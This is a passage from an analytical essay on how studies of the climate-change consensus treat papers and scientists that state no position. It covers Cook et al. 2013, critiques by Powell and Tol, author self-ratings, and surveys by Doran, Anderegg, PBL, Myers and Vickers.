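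Andy Skuce, one of the study's authors, replied to that last point with "Bingo". In Skeptical Science's *James Powell is wrong about the 99.99% AGW consensus*, he writes that the study was not an opinion poll and that the raters did not try to guess what authors believed. He says Powell makes the same mistake as the contrarians by deciding for himself what it means when a paper states no position. He then led a formal reply with seven co-authors, which he summarised for Skeptical Science. They call Powell's method circular because he has to assume that nearly everyone accepts human-caused warming before he can count papers with no stated position as accepting it.

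The reply also objects that Powell's rule misses most dissent, since implicit rejections greatly outnumber explicit ones. Roy Spencer, for example, is a climatologist who doubts that humans are the main cause of global warming. According to Nuccitelli, the 2013 search found five of Spencer's papers, and the volunteers rated four as having no position and one as implicitly minimising the human role. Powell's rule would count all five towards the consensus because none is an explicit rejection. Hansen, who disagrees with Spencer about the climate, also wrote several papers whose abstracts gave no view on the cause.

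Missing the implicit rejections changes Powell's percentage very little, however. Applied to the 2013 data, his rule gives 99.92 per cent if only the nine papers at level 7 count as rejections and 99.80 per cent if the 15 at level 6 also count. Adding the 54 implicit rejections lowers it to 99.35 per cent. From the first figure to the last, the number of rejections grows almost ninefold, but the percentage falls by only about half a point because the denominator includes thousands of papers that state no position. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much dissent there is.

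Skuce called Powell's point about novelty valid and accepted that the 2013 method may have "systematically overestimated the relative level of rejection". If dissenters are more likely to state their position, the true level of agreement is above 97 per cent. He knew of at least one exception, a paper by the astrophysicist Nir Shaviv that the volunteers had rated as an explicit endorsement. Shaviv complained that it really showed the sun's part in twentieth-century warming, and said that he couldn't put this more plainly because of the referees. Skuce and his co-authors also accepted that most scientists whose abstracts stated no position probably agree with the consensus, "but not all of them". By then the two sides were arguing over two or three percentage points and over whether anyone was entitled to fill that gap by assumption.

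### The test on plate tectonics

Powell read 500 recent articles on plate tectonics to show that the 2013 method fails on settled science. He found no endorsements and no rejections, so a stated-position share could not be calculated because its numerator and denominator were both zero. Skuce and his co-authors then applied the method to 331 abstracts published in 2015 in two geology journals. They counted any uncritical mention of a key element of the theory, such as sea-floor spreading or the ancient continent Pangaea, as an implicit endorsement. By that test, 95 abstracts endorsed plate tectonics, 236 took no position and none rejected it.

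The stated-position and non-rejection shares are therefore both 100 per cent. The whole-sample share is 29 per cent, slightly lower than the figure for human-caused warming. It falls to zero if only explicit endorsements count, as in the rule behind the 0.3 per cent figure, and plate tectonics would then be "a hoax", in the words of Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?*.

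This is good evidence against reading a low whole-sample share as disagreement. Geologists accept plate tectonics almost without exception, yet seven in ten of their abstracts don't mention it. But the test can't show that the 97 per cent method works, because any sample with at least one endorsement and no rejections will score 100 per cent. It also can't distinguish that method from Powell's, since both give the same result when nobody dissents. The number of endorsements also varied widely with the reader. Powell found none in 500 articles, while Skuce found five in 65 in an earlier trial.

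### Turning each rule around

A fair rule for counting papers with no stated position should also look fair when applied to the opposite view. Under the critics' rule, only nine papers reject the strong claim, because only nine explicitly attribute less than half of the warming to humans. They make up 0.08 per cent of the 11,944. Monckton lists them in his own table as 0.1 per cent but draws no conclusion from it. If 0.3 per cent means that scientists don't accept that humans are the main cause, then 0.08 per cent means that even fewer accept the alternative. Counting all 78 rejections, including implicit ones, raises the figure only to 0.7 per cent. The critics' rule shows that very few abstracts discuss how much of the warming is human, but it cannot show which answer scientists favour.

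Reversing Powell's rule gives a worse result. If every paper without an explicit endorsement counted as a rejection, 10,958 of the 11,944 papers, or 92 per cent, would count as rejecting human-caused warming. Powell would answer that the two cases differ because dissenters speak up and people who agree don't bother. He is probably right, but showing this requires evidence other than the number of papers that state no position.

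Nuccitelli, who co-wrote the study, is not entirely consistent. In the plate tectonics article for Skeptical Science, he says it is "not safe to assume" that a paper endorses the consensus just because it doesn't explicitly reject it. In the same sentence, he says it is safe to assume that a paper endorsing human-caused warming accepts the mainstream position on the amount. He rejects Powell's inference for the claim that humans cause warming, but uses a version of it for the stronger claim about how much they cause.

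He does have more evidence than Powell. An author who writes without qualification that humans are causing global warming probably means that they are the main cause. The inference is weaker for level 2 abstracts that mention only a contribution, and weaker still for the 2,910 papers that only imply a human role. Nuccitelli points out that the study counted papers that minimised the human share as rejections, so the 97 per cent excludes authors who said that humans were a minor cause, but not those who thought so without saying it. The 97.1 per cent therefore measures agreement with the weak claim, and the 237 self-rated papers are much better evidence of agreement with the strong one.

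### Whether the counting is worth doing

Some social scientists think counting the consensus was a mistake. In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann, Hulme and colleagues (2017) cite the dispute over papers with no stated position, noting that Oreskes and the 2013 team got different results from nearly the same abstracts. They decline to say who was right. They argue that a number meant to settle a public argument had instead drawn attention to the judgements behind it and "generated further doubt". In their view, research on politically contested science had made this predictable, because each side has a motive to pick apart the other's figures.

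They also object to the choice of which claim to measure agreement on. Scientists agree almost unanimously on the minimal claim that humans cause warming, but not on questions closer to policy. At the time, the UN's climate panel could not agree on a best estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. They don't think agreement among scientists moves governments very much, either. They credit the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals to the sudden discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and to a change of position by large chemical companies. Texas became the leading American state for wind power under Governor Rick Perry, who did not accept the consensus on warming.

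*A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging* (Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017) summarises the replies that Cook and Oreskes each published. Both accepted that climate policy takes more than public belief in a consensus, but still thought the message necessary. Cook warned of the dangers of neglecting it, and Oreskes observed that "no consensus" remained a contrarian talking point. They also cited market research in which fossil fuel companies had identified scientific uncertainty as useful for fighting regulation. *Why the 97% climate consensus is important* (Cook, van der Linden and colleagues) defends consensus figures on the grounds that nobody can be an expert on everything, so people need to know what the experts think.

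Skuce says the difference between 97 and 99.99 per cent is tiny compared with the gap between either figure and what the public believes. Powell thinks the difference matters, because a 3 per cent minority can present itself as the start of a scientific revolution, while a handful of authors cannot. Skuce replied with a geology professor's advice never to exaggerate a case, since that makes it easier to attack.

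In their rejoinder, Pearce and colleagues cite American surveys from 2017. Only 13 per cent of respondents knew that more than 90 per cent of climate scientists think human-caused warming is happening. Yet 58 per cent thought that warming was mostly human-caused, and 69 per cent of registered voters wanted the country to take part in the Paris climate agreement. People can therefore support climate policy without knowing how strong the scientific consensus is. But Cook and Oreskes were claiming that support would be higher if more people knew, and the surveys don't test that.

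## Testing whether the silent papers agreed

As a description of the whole field, the 97.1 per cent figure assumes that the authors of papers with no stated position agree at the same rate as the others. Call the silent share s, agreement among authors who stated a position p, and agreement among the silent authors q. Agreement across the whole set is then

(1 − s)p + sq

which equals p only if q = p. In the 2013 study s was 0.664 and p was 0.971. That fixes the first term at 0.326, and the rest depends on q.

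| Agreement among silent authors (q) | Calculation | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.326 + 0 | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.326 + 0.332 | 65.8% |
| 0.971 | 0.326 + 0.645 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 0.326 + 0.664 | 99.0% |

The bounds in the first and last rows are 66.4 points apart because 66.4% of the abstracts were silent. Collecting more abstracts would narrow the gap only if a smaller share of the new ones were silent. Every ten points by which agreement among the silent authors falls below agreement among the others lowers the overall rate by 6.6 points.

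An analyst can try to estimate q by explaining why authors leave the point out or by asking them, and Cook and colleagues did both.

### Why a scientist might not restate a settled point

In a 2007 book chapter, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes argued that experts writing for other experts focus on questions that are "still disputed or unanswered". Cook and colleagues took from this chapter the idea that scientists pass over settled points.

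Oreskes read silence as agreement in only some of the papers. She thought that researchers writing about the impacts of climate change evidently accepted that it was real, though she conceded that natural variability could have caused some of the impacts. But she called the papers on methods and past climates "essentially neutral", and suggested that some sceptics might have taken up the study of past climates to understand natural variation better.

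Journals may add to the number of papers that state no position. According to *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, once a field accepts a claim as fact, later papers take it for granted, and editors seldom want a test that only confirms it. The article also stresses that a community can accept a false claim. Silence of this kind would be evidence of what scientists accept, which is all a consensus study is meant to measure.

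In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman looked for consensus by mapping which papers cite which, without considering what any paper says. A divided field splits into clusters that mostly cite their own members, and a statistic called modularity measures how sharp the split is. They found that the divisions became less important as a consensus formed, for example on whether smoking or coffee causes cancer. Their *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) describes three patterns. Research can spiral, with each answer quickly raising new questions elsewhere, as they say climate research did. It can also circle the same question, as work on smoking did in the 1950s, or stay flat while scientists answer irrelevant outside critics, as in work on vaccines and autism.

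Cook and colleagues cite Shwed and Bearman's work as independent evidence that a consensus on human-caused warming formed in the early 1990s. The evidence is attractive because a paper with no stated position still has a list of references. But Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method cannot tell approving citations from hostile ones. Shwed and Bearman replied that sorting citations would take expert judgement, which they had designed the procedure to avoid. Their reply explains why the method ignores the distinction, but does not show that the distinction is unimportant.

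*Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) reports that modularity, measured on a related kind of citation network, also falls when a new research area comes together, whether or not there was a controversy to resolve. Larger networks tended to have somewhat lower modularity. Climate research was young and growing fast in the 1990s, so some of the change in its citations may have come from growth rather than agreement.

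### The rise in silence after 1991

If scientists stop restating a point once it is settled, the share of papers that take no position should grow as agreement strengthens. Cook and colleagues found that the share of abstracts with no position did grow, by 0.87 ± 0.28 percentage points a year from 1991 to 2011, or about 17 points in total. In an online discussion, Cook called this "an elegant confirmation" of a prediction by Oreskes. The Oreskes passage that his study cites contains no prediction about change over time, but a rise does follow from her reasoning. Drifting standards among the volunteers can't have produced the rise, because they saw the abstracts in random order and without dates.

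A change in the papers' subjects might have increased the share that took no position. Tol found that papers on impacts and mitigation made up a growing share of the set. He argued that this changing mix of subjects explained a different trend, the slight overall rise in endorsement among papers with a position. He showed that endorsement did not rise significantly within impacts and mitigation or within methods and past climates.

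His counts don't support the same argument about silence. Abstracts on impacts and mitigation were silent 65 per cent of the time, and those on methods and past climates 71 per cent, so growth in the first group should have lowered the silent share slightly. A shift from mitigation (43 per cent silent) to impacts (78 per cent) would have raised it, but a 17-point rise would have required about half of all papers to move between those two topics, and mitigation made up only 28 per cent of the set.

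A change in the mix of papers within each subject is harder to rule out. "Impacts" includes both an ecology paper that models the effects of warming and one on marine predators that mentions climate change once. If later years brought more papers of the second kind, the share stating no position would have risen without any change in scientists' opinions.

In their reply to Tol, Cook and colleagues say that a changing mix of subjects is a sign of a strengthening consensus, because researchers leave the settled question and move on to effects and remedies. They add that the mix changed about halfway through the period, while the shift in endorsement came in the first quarter. The timing is a fair point against Tol. The broader argument is plausible but hard to test, since a rise in papers stating no position and a change in subjects would both count as evidence for it, and money or public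 concern could also draw people into studying impacts. Oreskes had noticed a recent increase in papers on methods and past climates in her own sample, and attributed it to concern about climate change.

A commenter on the Climate Audit blog post *UnderCooked Statistics* (2013) suggested instead that endorsements had given way to silence at about the time people realised that temperatures had stopped rising. If scientists had been losing confidence, papers rejecting human-caused warming should have become more common. But among papers rated by their own authors, the share of rejections fell by a quarter of a percentage point a year.

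The post's author, RomanM, objected that Cook and colleagues had calculated that trend by giving every year equal weight, though the early years had far fewer papers. With weights that allow for this, the fall in rejections shrinks to 0.15 points a year. The study also reported no clear change over time in the share of papers whose authors rated them as having no position, but with the corrected weights RomanM found a rise of 0.60 points a year (p = 0.04). A second model, better suited to percentages, gave the same slope with a lower p-value. The share of papers with no position therefore seems to have grown even when whole papers are rated, and not only abstracts.

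RomanM had to read the data off a published graph, and he counted 781 papers with no position, 20 more than the study reported. Rounding probably explains the difference. When two authors rated the same paper, the team averaged their ratings, and in its published total it counted anything below 4 as an endorsement. A later tabulation of whole-number ratings gives 778 papers with no position, close to RomanM's figure, so the team probably rounded averages such as 3.5 up to 4 before drawing the graph.

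The trend is consistent with scientists no longer restating settled points and fits poorly with a loss of confidence. But it would look much the same if the search had picked up more papers peripheral to climate research.

### Asking the authors

Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors, usually a paper's first or corresponding author, and invited them to rate their own full papers on the same seven-level scale. Of these, 1,200 (14 per cent) replied. Exclusions left ratings of 2,142 papers from 1,189 people.

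The volunteers put 62.5 per cent of these papers in the middle group, which neither endorsed nor rejected human-caused warming, while the papers' own authors put 35.5 per cent there. Of the papers whose abstracts stated no position, 53.8 per cent endorsed human-caused warming, according to their authors. Cook (2013), in *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, compares these abstracts to those of geography papers, few of which mention that the Earth is round.

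Among papers that had silent abstracts but proved to have a position, at least 95 per cent endorsed the consensus. This minimum comes from the published totals, in which authors rated only 39 papers as rejections and about 720 papers with silent abstracts as endorsements. The exact figure is higher. Cook released the ratings for 2,136 papers, withholding six whose authors might have been identifiable, and a commenter on his post cross-tabulated the ratings.

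| Volunteers' rating of the abstract | Author says the paper endorses | Author says no position | Author says it rejects | Endorsement among papers with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (787) | 594 | 181 | 12 | 98.0% |
| No position or uncertain (1,339) | 722 | 597 | 20 | 97.3% |
| Rejection (10) | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30.0% |
| All (2,136) | 1,319 | 778 | 39 | 97.1% |

The authors' own ratings come closest to measuring q. Among papers with silent abstracts whose authors reported a position, 97.3 per cent endorsed the consensus, compared with 96.9 per cent of papers whose abstracts had taken a position either way. The range from chance alone is about 96 to 98 per cent for the first figure, or a little wider because many authors rated more than one paper. Authors rated 75 papers with silent abstracts as endorsing the strong claim that humans are the main cause of warming, and three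 as attributing less than half of the warming to humans.

The table also supports the claim that scientists leave the point out of abstracts. The volunteers found no position in the abstracts of 55 per cent of the papers that authors rated as endorsements.

For the 181 papers in the first row, volunteers thought that the abstract endorsed human-caused warming, but the authors said that the paper took no position. Cook explains differences between the two sets of ratings by saying that one measures the abstract and the other the full paper. That can explain why a paper takes a position when its abstract doesn't, but not the reverse, because the abstract is part of the paper. Authors said that their papers took no position for 26 per cent of the implicit endorsements and 16 per cent of the explicit ones that didn't say how much of the warming humans caused, so Tol had some reason to suspect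 that volunteers were reading implicit endorsements into the text. This has little effect on the 97 per cent figure, since authors rated only 12 of the 787 papers as rejecting human-caused warming.

Authors also make mistakes when they rate their own papers. The commenter found that at least 3 per cent of the papers had two authors who disagreed about the rating, and that one author had taken "endorse" to mean "is evidence of". In one case the volunteers rated an abstract as saying that humans are the main cause of warming, and the author gave the paper the rating at the opposite end of the scale.

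Tol thinks the comparison discredits the study. He calculates that 63 per cent of the abstract ratings differ from the authors' ratings, and that agreement between the two is only 10 per cent, on a scale where 0 per cent is what chance would produce and 100 is perfect. He says the data "fail their own validation test". Cook and colleagues answer that the self-ratings are a separate measure and were never supposed to match. But they did use the self-ratings in the 2013 paper to ease worries about biased volunteers, and poor agreement matters for that purpose. It matters much less for estimating q, because the authors' ratings of the silent papers would be just as informative without the volunteers' ratings.

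### How Tol arrived at 91 per cent

Tol took another approach to the silent papers, estimating how many of them the volunteers had misclassified. The first two raters disagreed on 33 per cent of abstracts. If raters err at random, each must get about 18.5 per cent of abstracts wrong for a pair to disagree that often, and both will make the same mistake on 0.6 per cent. Tol assumed that whoever settled the disagreements was also wrong 18.5 per cent of the time, which adds errors on another 6.1 per cent of abstracts. On these assumptions, 6.7 per cent of the final ratings, or about 800 abstracts, were wrong.

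He also had to decide what ratings to give those 800. When the raters settled their disagreements, they had tended to move abstracts towards the rejection end of the scale. Tol applied the same pattern of moves to all the abstracts he assumed were misrated, whatever their original rating. This raised the number of rejections from 78 to 379 and lowered the consensus to 91 per cent.

The same one-level step has different effects at different points on the scale, which is a problem for Tol's correction. A step towards rejection moves an implicit endorsement into the no-position group, and it turns an abstract with no position into an implicit rejection. Most of the raters' actual moves towards rejection started from implicit endorsement. But two-thirds of all the abstracts were in the no-position group, so the correction turned 293 silent abstracts into rejections and only 239 into endorsements.

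Cook and colleagues checked this against the raters' actual changes. Of the abstracts that raters moved out of the no-position group, 98 per cent went to endorsement and 2 per cent to rejection. If the same 6.7 per cent error rate is applied in those proportions, the consensus rises from 97.1 to 97.2 per cent. They also note that Tol "does not identify a single one" of the 300 or so extra rejections, though he could have looked for them in the released data, which included titles and ratings.

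The authors' own ratings are also evidence against Tol's correction. If it were right, rejections should outnumber endorsements among the misfiled silent papers, but authors reported 722 endorsements and 20 rejections. Scaling those counts up to all 7,970 abstracts in the middle group gives roughly 119 rejecting papers, so the full papers probably contain more dissent than the 78 rejections that the volunteers found in abstracts. The same scaling gives about 4,300 more endorsements.

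Tol also reached 89.9 per cent with a second calculation. He holds that papers on impacts and mitigation should all be rated neutral, which makes the volunteers wrong about 35 per cent of them, and he assumed that they misjudged papers on methods and past climates just as often. But the 35 per cent really measures how often the volunteers followed a rule that Tol rejects, rather than how often they made errors, and that rule has nothing to do with papers on methods and past climates.

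He never argued that the consensus was false. His 2014 article says he has "very little reason to doubt" the consensus, but that the study failed to demonstrate it. The abstract of his later *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* doesn't repeat the 91 per cent figure, and says that answering his remaining questions would make the study "our best estimate of the consensus".

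### The authors who didn't reply and the papers that stayed silent

The self-ratings come from a small minority of the people invited. Of the 1,189 authors with usable ratings, Cook and colleagues classed 746 as endorsing the consensus, 28 as rejecting it and 415 as having no position. If the other invitees could hold any view, the share of all invitees endorsing the consensus could be anywhere from 9 to 99.7 per cent. That range is too wide to be useful, so the check helps only if the authors who replied resemble those who didn't.

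Tol correctly points out that the self-rated papers are not representative of the full set, but the differences that can be checked from the abstracts are modest. The team obtained an author's rating for 20 per cent of the papers with endorsing abstracts, 17 per cent of those with silent ones and 15 per cent of those with rejecting ones. Reweighting the table to match the full set of abstracts gives 96.9 per cent endorsement among papers with a position. Tol's own correction puts dissent at 4 per cent, which would make endorsement 96 per cent.

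Authors may still have decided whether to reply for reasons that don't show in their abstracts. Someone who disliked Skeptical Science might have deleted the email, or might have been especially keen to answer it. For true endorsement to be as low as 90 per cent among papers that took a position their abstracts didn't state, authors whose papers rejected the consensus would have to have been a quarter as likely to reply as those whose papers endorsed it. The response rates for rejecting and endorsing abstracts differ by a factor of only 1.3, though the team had ratings for just 12 of the 78 rejecting papers.

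Papers that stated no position even in their full text make up 35.5 per cent of the self-rated set. With s = 0.355 and p = 0.972, the formula gives bounds on agreement of 62.7 and 98.2 per cent. A majority of the self-rated papers endorse human-caused warming, whatever the silent papers' authors think. For agreement to reach 90 per cent, about 77 per cent of those authors would have to agree.

The self-ratings cannot show whether scientists whose papers took no position agreed that humans are causing warming, because the team had told them to rate what the paper said, not what they believed. Tol argues that some may have disagreed but left the subject out, because a paper on impacts or policy is harder to publish if it disputes human-caused warming. He offers no evidence of how often that happens, and the self-ratings would not identify these dissenters, who would honestly have rated their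 papers "no position".

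## Climate scientists who gave no view: surveys and signed declarations

Researchers who want to know what scientists believe, rather than only what their papers say, have to survey them or find declarations they have signed. Both methods have produced consensus figures close to 97 per cent, but both leave out a large part of the field.

### From 10,257 invitations to 77 answers

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, published the best-known survey in January 2009. They took names from a directory of university geoscience departments and American government research centres, and wrote a questionnaire that took less than two minutes to complete. They asked whether average global temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed about the same since before 1800, and whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing them. The second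 question covers only the weak claim, since a factor can be significant without being the main one.

| Step | Scientists remaining |
|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 10,257 |
| Completed the survey | 3,146 |
| Had written more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change | about 267 |
| Also gave climate science as their field | 79 |
| Have a counted answer on human activity | 77 |
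| Answered yes | 75 |

The famous 97.4 per cent is 75 out of 77. Among all the respondents, 82 per cent said yes.

The biggest loss is the 7,111 people who never completed the survey. The fourth row shows an odder loss of about 190 respondents who published mainly on climate change but did not count as climate specialists, because the form let them choose only one field. An oceanographer who wrote only about warming seas would have dropped out here. The published report does not explain why two of the 79 specialists have no counted answer to the second question.

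Critics object that a claim about "97 per cent of climate scientists" should not rest on 77 people, fewer than one in a hundred of those invited. If the 77 were a random sample from a much larger group, sampling error alone would mean the true figure could be anywhere from about 91 to 99 per cent. A sample of this size is too small to distinguish 97 from 92 per cent, but big enough to establish a large majority of whatever population it represents.

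It is harder to say whether the result represents climate specialists in general. If specialists replied at the same rate as everyone else, Doran and Zimmerman had invited about 257 of them and 178 did not reply. Agreement among the 257 could then be anywhere from 29 to 99 per cent.

Defenders of the survey usually point out that agreement rose with expertise. According to Skeptical Science, 77 per cent of the respondents who were not climatologists and did not publish research said yes, about 20 points below the figure for active climatologists. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Doran and Zimmerman picked a subgroup for its high agreement, since most readers would have chosen active specialists beforehand. It doesn't address the specialists who never replied. A sceptic could also argue that people who already believe in the problem are more likely to make a career of it, which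 would produce the same pattern.

The pattern was uneven, too. Only 23 of 36 meteorologists (64 per cent) and 48 of 103 economic geologists (47 per cent) said yes.

### Signatures and authorship

Gavin and Eric (2010), writing on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, called the response rates of such surveys "pitiful". They said researchers therefore often use a proxy for opinion, which may or may not suit the claim in question.

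Anderegg, Prall and colleagues used such a proxy in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (2010). They collected the names of 1,372 researchers from public documents and classed each as convinced or unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused warming. The unconvinced had signed statements or petitions expressing some form of doubt. The convinced had either signed one of four letters and declarations or contributed to the 2007 physical science report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The study left out scientists who had done none of these things.

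Prall's list of the documents, the University of Toronto's *Links to source documents*, includes a declaration with 212 signers, issued at the time of the 2007 Bali climate talks, and a letter from 130 members of a Canadian scientific society. It also includes a letter in which 37 people complained to the British broadcaster Channel 4 about a film called *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, and signing that letter was enough for a scientist to be counted as convinced.

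About two-thirds of the 1,372 researchers were in the convinced group. That share depends on which petitions the team found and how hard the organisers had worked for signatures, so it is not an estimate of how many scientists agree. The study's 97 per cent figure describes only its leading researchers. One of the 50 most published was unconvinced. For the comparison of expertise, the team dropped anyone with fewer than 20 climate publications, which left the "more than 900" researchers mentioned in the press release, *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis* (2010).

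Anderegg and colleagues treated 619 IPCC contributors as convinced, although nobody had asked them their views. In a response on RealClimate, they acknowledged that this was an assumption, but argued that anyone who rejected the report's most basic conclusions would probably have stepped down. They also found that 117 of the 619 had signed one of the convinced group's letters and one had signed an unconvinced statement. IPCC authorship was the only evidence of the views of the remaining contributors, about 500 people, who made up more than half of the convinced group.

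The assumption looks safe, because 117 of the 118 contributors who had signed something agreed, and the team got similar results when it repeated the analysis using signatures alone. But the signature check has the familiar weakness that it is only valid if the 500 who signed nothing thought like the 118 who did.

Some critics objected that the IPCC's reports are neutral on policy, whereas the four letters all call for policies. This seems a better argument against using the letters. A scientist who accepted that humans were warming the planet but disliked the proposed policies had a reason not to sign, and so could have been left out.

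One researcher complained that the study had classed him as unconvinced because of a statement he signed in 1992. The team replied that moving him would strengthen its result, since none of the top 50 would then be unconvinced. That is true, but an 18-year-old signature is poor evidence of what somebody thought at the time of the study. Three people appeared in both the convinced and unconvinced groups, and two of them had unwittingly added their names to a statement they did not support.

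Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) defended their "objective classification" of experts in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, an answer to a published letter. On RealClimate they argued that the scientists had, in effect, sorted themselves by what they chose to sign. That is fair for the signatories, but the researchers themselves decided what authorship meant for the 500 others.

They acknowledged that some employers forbid staff to sign public statements and that some scientists refuse on principle, so "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". They cited surveys, including Doran and Zimmerman's, to show that the undeclared scientists probably agreed. A count of signatures, whether from climate scientists or AI researchers, can't by itself show whether those who didn't sign agree.

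### "Unknown", "I do not know" and "other"

In March and April 2012 the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL ran a much more detailed survey, which Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues (2014) reported in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*. PBL invited about 6,550 people, and 1,868 (29 per cent) answered the first question. Most of those invited were found by searching for papers on "global warming" or "global climate change" from 1991 to 2011, the same phrases and years that Cook and colleagues used. Many of them must therefore have written abstracts that Cook's volunteers rated, including some that stated no position.

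The team also invited about 200 people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science, to be sure of hearing the main criticisms. Strengers, Verheggen and Vringer (2015) report in *Climate Science Survey* that this group made up almost 5 per cent of respondents, and they think including it exaggerated dissent by a few percentage points.

The first question was what fraction of the warming since the mid-twentieth century came from greenhouse gases. Respondents could choose a range, from less than 0 to more than 100 per cent. (More than 100 is possible because other pollution has offset some of the warming.) Instead of a range, 22 per cent chose "unknown due to lack of knowledge", "I do not know" or "other". In a later question, respondents described in words how much greenhouse gases and five other factors had contributed since pre-industrial times, and only 4 per cent gave an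 undetermined answer.

For that later question, the team counted people as agreeing if they rated greenhouse gases the strongest cause of warming or tied for strongest (Verheggen, 2014, *FAQ for the article "Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming"*).

| What counts as agreement | Who is left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming | Nobody | 65% |
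| | The 164 who answered "I do not know" | 72% |
| | Everyone with an undetermined answer | 84% |
| The same, with at least 95 per cent confidence | Nobody | 43% |
| | The 164 who answered "I do not know" | 47% |
| Greenhouse gases were the strongest or joint strongest cause | Nobody | 83% |
| | Everyone with an undetermined answer | 86% |

In *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus*, Verheggen (2015) argues for leaving out the undetermined answers because they reflect the difficulty of the first question. If scientists were asked to pick an exact percentage between −200 and 200, he says, hardly anyone would try, and it would be silly to conclude that the consensus had vanished. He reports that 100 of the 129 comments from people with undetermined answers mentioned the difficulty. But those comments came from less than a third of the roughly 410 people who gave such answers, and people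 who found the question hard had the most reason to comment.

The answers to the two questions are better evidence. Between the first question and the later one, the undetermined share fell by 18 points and agreement rose by the same amount, while disagreement stayed at about 13 per cent. Most of the people who couldn't put a number on the greenhouse contribution apparently thought it was the largest, or tied for largest, when they could answer in words. The totals don't prove this, because "joint strongest" is an easier test than "more than half", so some people may have disagreed on the first question and agreed on the later one, and 121 respondents had dropped out in between. But surveys rarely get a second answer from people who gave no view, and here the second answers favour Verheggen's reading.

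His team treats the three escape options as one category, though they mean different things. Someone who ticks "I do not know" is describing their own knowledge, but a specialist who ticks "Unknown due to lack of knowledge" may be asserting that nobody can yet say how much of the warming is due to greenhouse gases. Cook and colleagues kept in their denominator the abstracts that expressed that kind of doubt. Doing the same here would mean removing only the people who answered "I do not know", which gives 72 per cent, or a little more if the "other" answers are also removed. For the precise claim about half of the warming, that figure is at least as defensible as 84 per cent.

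Agreement increased with publication record, just as Doran and Zimmerman had found that it increased with expertise. The paper's abstract says that 90 per cent of respondents with more than ten climate papers, about half of all respondents, "explicitly agreed" that greenhouse gases were the dominant driver. Verheggen explains that this figure averages the results of both questions and excludes undetermined answers. The abstract does not mention the exclusion, so a reader would naturally take the 90 per cent as a share of everyone in the group.

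The 43 and 47 per cent figures come from a blog post, Fabius Maximus' *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (2015). The survey had asked the 1,222 people whose answer was "more than half" how confident they were, and the post counts only the 797 who were at least 95 per cent sure. It compares this with the IPCC's statement about greenhouse gases. Verheggen replied that the IPCC had called that statement "very likely", which means more than 90 per cent. A scientist who ticked "very likely" therefore agreed exactly with the IPCC but was left out of the post's count. A later note in the post says that science and public policy typically require 95 per cent. That is a reason to want more certainty, but it doesn't affect whether scientists agree with the IPCC.

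In the same questionnaire, the team also asked respondents to estimate how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and told them to skip the question if they didn't know or thought the answer was unknown. A blank here meant the same as ticking "I do not know" on the first page. The team then asked those who left it blank why, which makes these blanks much easier to interpret than most.

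### The same survey ten years on

Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed Earth scientists again in 2019 and asked about a stricter claim, that the planet is warming mostly because of human activity. They sent 10,929 invitations and received 2,780 responses (25 per cent). Among all respondents, 91 per cent agreed, nine points more than Doran and Zimmerman found for the weaker claim. Agreement among meteorologists rose from 64 to 91 per cent.

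Myers and colleagues had a larger group of specialists. They independently confirmed 153 respondents as climate experts instead of relying only on people's own descriptions of their expertise. Of the 153, 98.7 per cent agreed, including all those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019.

The study's abstract does not state how undecided answers were counted in these percentages. This hardly matters for the experts, because 98.7 per cent of 153 is 151 people, which leaves two who could have been opposed or unsure. It matters more for the 91 per cent figure, where as many as one respondent in eleven might have been undecided rather than opposed. The response rate was also five percentage points lower than in the earlier survey, so some of the rise could reflect a change in who answered.

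### One statement and a neutral button

Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and a large group of colleagues tried to raise response rates by asking very little of scientists. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. In most cases, a scientist received a very short email from someone at their own institution, linking to a single statement and five buttons ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neutral" in the middle. For the trial in June 2023, they chose a statement that hardly any scientist would dispute, namely that science has established the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt".

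The researchers invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and received 6,807 responses, a response rate of 33.9 per cent. That is higher than in most surveys of scientists, but only three percentage points above Doran and Zimmerman's. More than 55 per cent replied at four of the institutions.

Overall, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. This figure counts neutral answers as not agreeing, which is one of several options Vickers and colleagues present. They note that people choose "neutral" for different reasons, including to hide that they are not really answering. An analyst who thinks most neutral answers are of that kind could leave them out. The analyst could also give "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" double weight. Depending on these two choices, the same answers give four different percentages.

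Some of the 6.8 per cent shortfall in agreement had little to do with scientists' views about viruses. At CONICET, Argentina's national research council, only 78 per cent agreed. The team later asked scientists there about a Spanish sentence saying that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, with no mention of reasonable doubt. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. The team suspects that people had found the original phrase awkward, or that an email from a philosopher had made them think the question was philosophical.

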